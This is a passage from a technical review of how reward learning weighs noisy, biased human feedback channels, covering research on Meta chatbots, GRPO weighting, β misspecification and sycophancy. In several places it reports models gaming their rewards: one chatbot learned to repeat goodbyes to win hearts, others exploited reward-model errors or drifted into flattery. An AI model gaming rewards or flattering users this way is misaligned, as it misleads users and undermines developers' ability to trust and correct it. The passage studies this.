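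Users also criticise answers without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. Developers would need software to find such messages among millions, which adds another source of error. In their test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

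Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and the researchers trained two smaller models on 20,000 rewritten answers at a time. On 80 short questions, training on answers rewritten with the complaint gave better results in three of four combinations of model and dataset. On longer and more detailed questions, it gave worse results in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that the models learned to guess at users' unstated wishes, which makes their answers worse when a request is already clear.

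Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't sort messages into praise and complaints. They ask how the model would have answered if it had known what the user would say next. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. For each word (strictly, each token) of the original answer, the method computes

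ln(probability with the follow-up in view / probability without it)

If the objection lowers the probability of a word from 50% to 5%, the result is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities should barely move, so the message has little influence on training.

This gives each message its own weight without a β. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, then by Bayes' rule the total for an answer would measure how much more likely the user's message was after that answer than after a typical one. The language model therefore serves as the error model for its own users. But the weight depends on how much a message changes the model's probabilities, which may have little to do with whether the user is right.

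The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, one model improved from 37.9 to 46.1 and the other three gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. Most other changes were small, and the model that gained most on AlpacaEval fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding questions.

Simple rules can also set the weight of a message. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only if the user could check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. For example, a user's thanks for a piece of code is good evidence that the code works if they ran it, but very weak evidence if they only glanced at it.

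### Hearts and thumbs-up clicks

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training with users' clicks. The first, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Because only about 0.1% of replies get one, they raised the share to 10% in the training data. They combined this reward model with a helpfulness model and a safety model, both trained on annotators' comparisons.

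They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights for hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the resulting chatbots, each of which answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

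With the highest weight, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. But people often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. At 0.1, the researchers saw no such repetition, but goodbyes still almost tripled.

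Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1. They suggested that a future system could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two together.

The second account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of a model for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared answers, rewrote bad ones and answered questions about specific faults. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, give a thumbs-up or leave some other reaction.

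They made annotators' comparisons the main reward because clicks stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Clicks were also systematically biased. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so a model trained on clicks favoured long answers over questions. Many clicks also came at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was complimentary. Rewarding them encourages flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

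The team therefore kept clicks out of reinforcement learning. They had the model write several candidate answers to a prompt, ranked them partly by predicted clicks, and used the best ones as examples for supervised fine-tuning. This limits how far the model can exploit errors in the click predictions, since the ranking can only select from answers the model has already written.

They also limited how strongly they optimized for the annotators' preferences. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. After release, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward model.

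### A weight for each response

All these weights apply to a whole channel or category of feedback. A reward model's scores may also be much more uncertain for some responses than for others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each response based on how uncertain its score is.

Their method modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, and the reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely.

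The paper gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A short, helpful answer scores 8, while the reward model mistakenly gives 20 to a padded answer full of buzzwords. Suppose the other two score 5 and 3. The average is then 9 and the standard deviation is 6.6, so the normalized scores are (8 − 9) / 6.6 = −0.15 for the helpful answer and (20 − 9) / 6.6 = 1.67 for the padded one. Training on these scores would push the chatbot towards padding.

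To prevent this, the reward model predicts a range for each score. The researchers hold back 20% of the training ratings and adjust the width of the ranges until about 90% of those ratings fall inside. A wide range means a high noise variance. The weight of a response is

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance is the part of the spread in scores that reflects real differences in quality. The method estimates it by subtracting the group's average noise variance from the total variance. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three, so the average is 25.75. The total variance is 43.5, so the signal variance is 43.5 − 25.75 = 17.75.

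| Answer | Score | Noise variance | Weight | Push under GRPO | Push with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and helpful | 8 | 1 | 17.75 / 18.75 = 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Padded | 20 | 100 | 17.75 / 117.75 = 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.39 |

The last column also divides by the standard deviation of the signal, 4.2, instead of 6.6. The push towards padding falls by about three quarters. But the helpful answer still counts as below average, because the method uses the plain average of the scores, which gives the mistaken 20 as much weight as any other score. Inverse-variance weighting, as in the mug example, would put the average at 5.4 and make the helpful answer's push positive.

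The printed formula also overstates the noise. It divides the full width of the 90% range by 1.645 to get a standard deviation, but in a normal distribution that range is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The noise variance is therefore four times too large, and doubtful answers get less weight than they should under the method's assumptions.

Pan and colleagues tested the ranges on three datasets of rated answers. On the half of HelpSteer's test answers where the model's uncertainty was lowest, its R² was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary reward model on a random half. The ranges therefore help identify trustworthy scores. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that their method reduces exploitation of the reward model and improves chatbots, but they ran no reinforcement learning experiments, so the benefit of the weights remains untested.

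These weights need no separate expert labels, unlike the weights that Driss and colleagues learned from a small trusted set. Like Metz and colleagues' uncertainty weights, they can't detect bias. For example, a reward model trained on hearts could predict with high confidence that a goodbye will receive a heart, and the goodbye would then get a weight close to 1.

### How developers choose the weights

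Developers disclose very different amounts about their weights. Han and colleagues give all three and say they found them by simply trying different values. Nie and colleagues explain which channels they used at each stage but say only that they "carefully tuned" the proportions of training data. NVIDIA has released its datasets along with the strength weights and many training settings.

None of these reports describes fitting a reliability parameter, such as β, to each channel. The reports come from only two companies, and other developers may fit such parameters, whether or not they publish the work.

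One reason to set weights by hand is that the channels often represent different goals, whereas Bayesian weighting assumes a single reward function. At Meta, predicted hearts tended to rise with helpfulness but fall with safety. Even if the developers knew exactly how reliable each channel was, they would still have to decide how much safety to give up for a more likeable chatbot.

Companies with millions of users can also measure some results directly. Nie and colleagues wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people use the chatbots and how much. They tested each new version on a random group of users for a week, and seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement. Han and colleagues could predict the result of such a test and reject a bad version before release, because their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real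 users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

Trying different weights takes a lot of computation. Han and colleagues compared three weights, and each training run used 256 high-end processors for one to two days, for a total of roughly 18,000 to 37,000 processor-hours.

Tuning on held-out evaluations also depends on how reliable those evaluations are. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers, and measured how often a reward model agreed with the annotators before and after training on this kind of data. The trained models in the table learned either from one randomly chosen verdict per pair or only from the unanimous pairs.

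| Reward model | Agreement with one random annotator | Agreement on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Trained on one random verdict per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Trained on unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |

Removing disputed pairs from the training data made almost no difference, because much of the noise averaged out. Removing them from the test data showed an improvement of about 4 points, which was barely visible when the test relied on single verdicts. A developer who compared weights using single verdicts could easily have missed a better setting.

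## What happens when the noise in a channel is misjudged?

Every system that combines channels assumes some level of noise in each one, even if nobody has measured it. If the assumed β is too high, the robot takes mistakes for preferences. If it is too low, the robot usually just learns more slowly, although a low β can also lead to errors when several channels compete.

### Why overestimating β usually costs more

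Suppose the detour around the laptop is worth 1 more than the direct path, and the person's true β is 0.5. The person picks the wrong path 38% of the time, so the robot should count a wrong answer as evidence against the truth at odds of e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1. If the robot assumes β = 5 instead, it expects mistakes only 0.7% of the time and counts the same answer at odds of e^5, or about 148 to 1.

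Asking several times helps only a little. If this robot asks five times, there is a 28% chance that most of the answers are wrong, in which case it will be at least 99.3% sure of the wrong preference. A robot with the right β would also favour the wrong preference, but after a 3–2 split it would be only 62% sure, so it would have a reason to keep asking.

Setting β too high can also change which explanation the robot finds most likely. Suppose the robot considers that the person might not care which path it takes, and that each answer is a coin flip. The table gives the odds between this explanation and the truth after ten typical answers.

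| True β | Right answers | Assumed β | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 for the truth |
| 0.5 | 6 of 10 | 5 | 500,000 to 1 against the truth |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 5 | 960 to 1 for the truth |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 for the truth |

In the second row, the robot expects someone who cares to make almost no mistakes, so four mistakes convince it that the person is indifferent. More answers make this error worse, because when the true β is 0.5, assuming a β above about 1 leads the robot to the wrong conclusion in the long run. In the last row, the robot underestimates β, so it needs more answers to become confident, but it is moving towards the right conclusion.

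Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry, each about a single choice.

**Even if the person makes no mistake, the true reward function may not be among the best explanations of their choice.** The proof that it always is, whatever β the robot assumes, starts from the fact that the chosen option has the highest true reward, but it leaves out the sum in the denominator of the choice formula. At β = 1, a reward function that makes the detour worth 3 more gives the person's choice a probability of 95%, while the true one gives it only 73%. A weaker result holds for comparisons of two options. A correct answer is always more probable under the true reward function than under any reward function that prefers the other option.

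**The robot becomes more confident as β increases.** At β = 0, every reward function makes all options equally likely, so the robot learns nothing from a choice. As β approaches infinity, the likelihood of any reward function that ranks another option above the chosen one falls to zero, and the robot's belief concentrates on the rest. The proof covers only these two extremes, so it doesn't show that confidence rises at every value in between.

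**If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as β increases.** The denominator of the choice formula includes the best option, so the likelihood is at most exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much less the chosen option is worth than the best one. For a shortfall of 2, the limit is 67% at β = 0.2, 14% at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 5.

Ghosal and colleagues' calibration tests fit this pattern. Using a default β of 1 raised regret sharply when that value was too high, but hardly at all when it was too low. The estimated rewards were less accurate when β was too low, but the errors had little effect on which route the robot chose.

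The same held for short-sighted people, whose mistakes don't follow the choice formula. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 narrowed the performance gap between the robot and one with a fitted β, and raising it to 5 widened the gap. In another test, people were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible regret and 1 is no better than random behaviour, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of both biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the last two results can't be distinguished.

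### When a low β does harm

Ghosal and colleagues advise engineers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. Their evidence comes from tests with one channel at a time, in which all candidate reward functions had the same overall size.

If the size of the preference can vary, underestimating β makes the robot overestimate how strongly people prefer an option. Someone with a β of 5 picks the detour 99.3% of the time when it is worth 1 more. A robot that assumes a β of 0.5 infers from such consistent choices that the detour is worth 10 more. If the robot already counts the extra time as a loss of 2, it will take the detour when it shouldn't. Overestimating β makes the robot underestimate the preference. A robot that assumes a β of 5 for someone whose β is 0.5 infers that the detour is worth only 0.1 more, and rejects it even if the extra time is a loss of just 0.3.

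When feedback comes from several channels, underrating a reliable one can let a less reliable one determine the result. In the earlier example, one correction (β = 3) outweighed four comparisons (β = 0.5 each) and gave reward function A a probability of 73%. If cautious engineers lower the correction's β to 1 and keep the comparisons at 0.5, A's log-odds become 1 − 2 = −1, and its probability falls to 27%.

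This would make the robot less accurate over many such decisions. A correction with a β of 3 is right 95% of the time, and four comparisons with a β of 0.5 can never outweigh it, so a robot with the right values always follows the correction and is also right 95% of the time. A robot that assumes 0.5 for both channels takes a simple majority of the five answers and is right only 83% of the time. Assuming 3 for both gives the same 83%, because it also gives the channels equal weight. Lowering every β in proportion would have been safe here, but engineers can do that only if they already know the ratio between the channels.

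### Four corrupted channels in MAVRL

*MAVRL* tests what happens when a Bayesian system expects far less noise than it gets. The researchers generated much noisier feedback for their three grids but trained the model with its usual assumptions. They corrupted one channel at a time, then all four:

- **Comparisons:** the simulated person had a β of 0.01, so the answers were practically coin flips, while the model assumed 5.
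- **Demonstrations:** the true β was 0.1, while the model assumed 10.
- **Ratings:** the researchers added large random errors to the rewards behind the ratings, which the model didn't allow for.
- **Stops:** the supervisor was much slower to step in than the model assumed.

The table shows what percentage of its normal score each model kept. "Alone" means a model trained only on the corrupted channel, and "joint" means the model trained on all four channels.

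| Corrupted channel | Cliff, alone | Cliff, joint | Sparse reward, alone | Sparse reward, joint | Trap, alone | Trap, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79 | 90 | 25 | 90 | 55 | 96 |
| Demonstrations | 19 | 38 | 10 | 50 | 93 | 77 |
| Ratings | 72 | 100 | 51 | 100 | 59 | 105 |
| Stops | 35 | 100 | 22 | 90 | 100 | 105 |
| All four | – | 43 | – | 50 | – | 56 |

When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the joint model kept at least 90% of its score on every grid. Models that relied on only one of these channels fell to as little as 22% of their scores, and the model trained only on demonstrations fell to 10%. Two of the single-channel models seem robust on the trap grid, but they had scored only about 46 out of 100 there with good feedback.

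Corrupting the demonstrations cut the joint model to 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse-reward grid, about as much as corrupting all four channels. Each figure averages ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, so the gap between 38% and 43% is not meaningful. The gap between corrupting demonstrations and corrupting any other single channel is much larger. Corrupting demonstrations mattered less on the trap grid, where corrupting all four channels did more damage.

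The corrupted demonstration seems to have misled the joint model as well as depriving it of good evidence. In the main tests, every pair of uncorrupted channels scored at least 70 on the cliff and sparse-reward grids, including the pairs without demonstrations. The joint model with a corrupted demonstration scored 38 and 50, even though its other three channels were uncorrupted. It would probably have done better without the demonstration.

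One reason is that random errors could partly cancel across the many comparisons and ratings, but each grid had only one demonstration. MAVRL's objective may also weight that demonstration as heavily as all the comparisons together.

The likelihood of a demonstration is also the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the person takes five wrong steps, each worth 0.3 less than the best alternative. If the robot assumes β = 10, these steps shift its odds against the truth by a factor of e^15, or about 3 million. With the true β of 0.1, the factor would be e^0.15, or about 1.16, and the robot would almost ignore the demonstration.

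These results don't establish that demonstrations are always the most fragile channel. With 20 demonstrations per grid, more of the errors might have cancelled out. The four corruptions also aren't matched in size, since nobody can say how much noise in ratings is equivalent to a given change in β. The experiment has no condition in which the model's assumed noise is too high, so it can't test the advice to err low. Demonstrations can also do harm for other reasons, as in *Enduro*, where the expert played worse than the agents could.

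### How the wrong β leads to the wrong questions

A robot that can choose its questions also uses β to decide what to ask. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain:

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The robot calculates what its belief would be after each possible answer and weights the results by its estimated probability of each answer. It measures uncertainty in bits. Bıyık and colleagues' robot calculates the same quantity differently.

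Suppose the robot is undecided between two reward functions and can ask for either a comparison or a push, each of which favours one of the functions by 1. An answer would leave it 95% sure if the channel's β is 3, a gain of 0.72 bits, but only 62% sure if β is 0.5, a gain of 0.04 bits. If the robot has the two channels' β values swapped, it will keep asking for the less informative feedback.

Jeon and colleagues point out that the robot can also account for how much human time each kind of feedback takes. Their test favoured demonstrations at first and comparisons later. A robot that could use both learned more precisely than one limited to demonstrations, and faster than one limited to comparisons.

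In that test, the robot treated every answer as correct and ruled out all reward functions that conflicted with it, so noise played no part. The test also scored demonstrations by the average number of reward functions they would leave, but comparisons by the worst-case number, which may have favoured demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the best channel depends on β, even when every channel has the same β. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were noisy, but less informative when people were reliable.

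For example, suppose the person cares about only one of four features (distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height or tilt) and wants either more or less of it. That gives eight equally likely reward functions. A demonstrator can show any one of 48 routes. Eight of these each match a different reward function, scoring 1 under that function, −1 under its opposite and 0 under the other six. The remaining 40 score 0 under all eight functions. A comparison offers a choice between the two opposite routes for a single feature.

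| β | Gain from a comparison | Gain from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 bits | 0.008 bits |
| 5 | 0.25 bits | 2.1 bits |

At β = 0.5, the person demonstrates an ordinary route 83% of the time, which gives the robot no information. A comparison leaves out the ordinary routes, so even a careless answer is slightly informative. At β = 5, the person usually demonstrates exactly the route they want, which nearly identifies the reward function, while a comparison still covers only one feature, probably not the one that matters. The usual rule of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons therefore works poorly for someone who demonstrates badly.

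A wrong β can do harm both when the robot chooses a question and when it interprets the answer. To separate the two effects, Ghosal and colleagues tested all four combinations of a right or wrong β at each step, and repeated the test with different levels of reliability.

| Situation | Where the right β mattered most |
|---|---|
| Comparisons far more reliable (β = 10) than stops (1) or demonstrations (0.1); robot assumes 1 for all | Choosing the question |
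| Demonstrations (1) more reliable than comparisons (0.5) or stops (0.1); robot assumes 10 for all | Interpreting the answer |
| Comparisons most reliable; robot overestimates every channel | Both |

In the first situation, the robot underestimates comparisons, its best channel, and doesn't ask for enough of them. A low β is harmful here, even though it would do little harm to a robot that learned from comparisons alone. In the second, the robot still mostly asks for demonstrations, which are the best choice, but it trusts them too much.

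In their study with seven people, who did five trials each, the improvement from fitting β had a p-value of 0.0001 when the robot could choose the channel, 0.02 with demonstrations alone, and 0.34 with comparisons alone. These p-values are probably too small if the tests treated the 35 trials as independent.

The robot's surroundings also limit what it can learn from a question. In a kitchen without a laptop, no amount of feedback will reveal how much the person cares about laptops. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, published in July 2026, proves more generally that even unlimited, perfect feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible, some of which will fail in other environments.

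The paper's algorithm, HSCOT, therefore chooses environments first. It lists every constraint on the reward function that feedback could provide, such as "this route is at least as good as that one". It repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most new constraints until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Then it picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. In tests on two kinds of grid, the robot learned from 40 environments and then acted in 10 new ones. Its regret in the new environments was zero or nearly zero, and it was higher when the same amount of feedback was picked at random.

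The paper also reports that, with up to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, though comparisons came close from about 15 onwards. It proves that comparisons narrow the function down most when feedback is unlimited, because they can rank any two routes, including two bad ones. A demonstration shows only that the best route beats the alternatives from the same starting point.

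However, these results assume a teacher who knows the true reward function and never makes a mistake. A single wrong answer would permanently rule out the true reward function. If people answer each comparison correctly 95% of the time, they have only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The paper leaves noisy feedback to future work, so its ranking of the channels may not hold for people with a low β.

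### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

A model of the person can have the wrong β, or the formula itself may be wrong. Researchers have tried to establish how much this matters in general.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares how people's irrational behaviour affects a robot's learning with how misunderstanding that behaviour affects it. In simulations, a robot sometimes learned more from irrational people than from rational ones, as long as it had a correct model of their irrationality. It did much worse when it assumed that everyone followed the choice formula with a β of 10. In one example, a person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because the more distant one was out of sight. The robot inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

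In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of human choices guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward function. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones the model assumes.

In the worst case, even a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward function the robot infers. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible. For example, if a single reward weight can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the robot's estimate is off by more than 7.

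The construction works because an exact action on a continuous scale has almost no probability. Suppose the person sets the mug at exactly 10.3 centimetres. We can change how likely that exact height is under each reward function without changing any other height. The overall model hardly changes, but the robot now infers a different reward function from its only observation. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since real people's biases aren't confined to the exact actions that a robot happens to record.

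They also prove a more encouraging result, which requires people's choices to respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising the reward further must not make them switch back. Under this condition (strong log-concavity),

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the person's behaviour, or the model's, responds to changes in the reward. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the squared error. In their tests on grids and a lunar landing game, including one with human demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

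This guarantee can be very weak when people are noisy, because c is then small. In the opening example, the true β is 0.5 and the assumed β is 5. If the detour could be worth anywhere from 0 to 1 more, the divergence is 1.23 and c is about 0.06, so the formula allows a squared error of up to 42. The guarantee is useless here because no squared error in that range can exceed 1. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness condition fails.

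Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they find that very mild errors in the standard models of how people demonstrate, including the choice formula, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also analyse models that have the right form but the wrong parameter values. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), looks for the exact conditions under which each model tolerates errors.

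A worst-case theorem shows that a large error is possible, and Hong and colleagues' second result shows that some realistic conditions limit that error, so the two results are consistent. Neither gives the probability of a large error for a particular robot and person, and both concern demonstrations, so they don't show whether a second channel would help.

### Options the person never had

The robot can also be wrong about the choice set. In the lava grids that Freedman and colleagues simulated, some of these errors were much worse than others.

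Some mistakes about which options a person was choosing from do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the robot's expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set X or set Y, and the robot is as likely to mistake X for Y as the reverse. Regret can be negative because a mistaken robot sometimes does better than one that knows the true set. Swapping the two sets changes the sign of the regret, so the two cases cancel. A particular mistake can still be costly, and the result doesn't cover engineers who always err in the same direction.

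Errors in the robot's assumed choice set also change how confident it is. When the assumed set and the person's actual set both contained the best option, a robot that left out some of the person's options tended to be overconfident, and one that included extra options tended to be underconfident. Assuming too large a set therefore had a similar effect to assuming too low a β.

But low confidence didn't always prevent bad decisions. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", as people naturally might. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The person's best available route was long and crossed some lava, so the robot misjudged what they wanted. Its belief was less certain than it would have been with the right choice set, but acting on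 it still led to a regret of 0.666.

If the person does something outside the assumed choice set, the robot can detect that the set is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default behaviour. The robot can't detect the error this way when the set contains options that the person never noticed or couldn't carry out, because every choice the person makes still looks possible.

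## What happens when a channel is biased and the channels disagree?

Weighting channels by reliability suits errors that scatter around the right answer. If a channel's errors lean one way, a robot can measure their scatter perfectly and still give the channel far too much weight. A second channel may reveal the bias by disagreeing with the first, but the robot then has to decide what to do about the conflict.

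### Why a biased channel can look reliable

Suppose a person wants the mug 10 centimetres above the table. When they set the height by hand, the readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. When they use a gamepad, a quirk of the controls makes the readings average 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the gamepad readings vary less, inverse-variance weighting gives them four times the weight. The robot settles on 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 centimetres.

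More data makes the robot more confident in this wrong estimate. After one reading from each channel, it calculates a standard deviation of 0.45 centimetres for its estimate. After 100 readings from each, the estimate is still about 6.8 centimetres but the standard deviation is 0.045, so the true height is more than 70 standard deviations away.

Calibration on a known goal would reduce the damage, because it measures the distance from the right answer as well as the scatter. The gamepad's average squared error is 4² + 0.5² = 16.25, which cuts its weight to 6% and brings the estimate to 9.8 centimetres. But this treats the lean as extra noise, and the right weight for a biased channel depends on how much data there is. With 100 readings from each channel, the scatter has almost vanished from both averages while the lean of 4 centimetres remains, so the gamepad should get less than 0.1%. (A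 fitted β has the same limitation, though it can partly absorb a bias that looks like noise whatever the person's goal.)

The Dawid–Skene algorithm relies on agreement, so if three of the five people judging routes in the earlier example had shared a misunderstanding, it would probably have rated those three as accurate and the other two as careless.

### Errors that people share

Shared errors needn't be as constant as the gamepad's. Several people might watch the robot through the same badly placed camera, or follow the same vague instructions, and go wrong together on some tasks but not on others. The correlation ρ measures how much of their error they share. If each of n observations has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

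σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The formula splits each error into a part common to everyone, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the individual part. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.3.

| Observations | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 σ² | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.44 σ² | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.335 σ² | 3.0 |
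| 100 | 0.307 σ² | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 σ² | 3.3 |

A robot that multiplies the likelihoods of 100 such observations treats them as independent, so the standard deviation it calculates is about 5.5 times too small. Its 95% interval would contain the true value only about 28% of the time.

A second channel can therefore be worth more than extra data from the first. Twenty observations from one channel are worth 3.0 independent ones, while ten from each of two equally good channels are worth 5.4 if the errors shared within each channel have different causes. Much of this advantage disappears if one confused person supplies both channels.

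Correlation between errors also changes the best weights. In the earlier mug example, a careful setting of 10 centimetres (standard deviation 1) and a hurried push to 4 (standard deviation 3) had weights of 90% and 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 107% and −7%, and the estimate rises to 10.4 centimetres, above both readings. The low push suggests that the shared error is downwards, so the careful setting is probably a little low too. Few engineers would choose a negative weight by hand, and multiplying separate likelihoods can't produce one.

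### How training magnifies a shared preference

A language model can become far more biased than the people who trained it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They analyse the usual last stage of training, which seeks high rewards but penalises drift from the starting model. In the ideal case, this stage multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(s × reward) and rescales the results. Here s measures how strongly training pursues the reward. (The paper calls it β, but it is a different quantity from the rationality coefficient.)

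Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. Annotators who compare an agreeing answer with a correction pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient of 1, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. After training, the model agrees 34% of the time at s = 1, 54% at s = 5 and 76% at s = 10. Adding annotators with the same slight preference would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

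Training can make a behaviour more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 5% of agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.25, and at training strength s = 0.1 agreement becomes slightly rarer. At s = 1, the few scores of 5 outweigh the rest, and agreement rises from 30% to 57%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that contain it have a higher average value of exp(s × reward) than the answers without it.

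Ranking several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one can also magnify a bias. Nie and colleagues used this method, ranking answers partly by predicted clicks. If a reward model scores every answer that agrees with the user above every answer that corrects them, the highest-scoring of four answers from the model in the example will agree with the user 76% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

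### What more sources can and can't fix

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much it can help to use many sources with different biases.

In each of K rounds, a learner tries a behaviour, and M sources compare the result with that of a fixed reference behaviour. If an ideal judge would prefer the learner's result with probability 0.80 and a source prefers it with probability 0.75, the source deviates by 0.05 in that round. Each source's total deviation over all K rounds is at most ω.

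Regret has a special meaning in this paper. It measures how much less often the ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour to the reference than it would prefer the best possible behaviour, added up over the rounds. If the learner already knows how its actions affect the world, the paper's algorithm keeps the regret to roughly

√(K / M) + ω

This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for the number of features. The first term is the statistical error, which shrinks as sources are added. The second comes from the sources' bias and doesn't shrink. The table shows the sum of the two terms for 10,000 rounds.

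| Total deviation (ω) | 4 sources | 100 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 500 (0.05 in every round) | 550 | 510 | 500 |

Extra sources help a lot while ω is below about √(K/M) and very little above it. A channel with a constant bias belongs in the bottom row. Its ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bound on average regret per round never falls below 0.05.

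Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the loss due to ω in the worst case. They describe two worlds, one in which action 1 is slightly better and one in which action 2 is. In both worlds, the sources' deviations hide the difference, so their answers are coin flips. The learner therefore gets the same data in each world and can't tell which it is in.

Pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased can be much worse than the table suggests. The paper constructs a case in which the regret grows like ω√K, which for ω = 20 is 2,000 instead of 70. The new algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to rounds in which its model is still very uncertain, where a biased answer could do the most damage. But it gives every source in a round the same weight, so it limits the effect of bias without identifying the biased sources.

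The guarantee assumes that the sources' random errors are independent for any given pair of behaviours. It also requires engineers to set an upper limit on ω in advance, and may fail if the true value of ω is higher. If the learner has to discover how its actions affect the world, it faces a further disadvantage that extra sources don't reduce, because they all judge the same behaviour. The paper is purely theoretical, so the size of ω for real annotators remains unknown.

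### When Alice says toast and chooses cake

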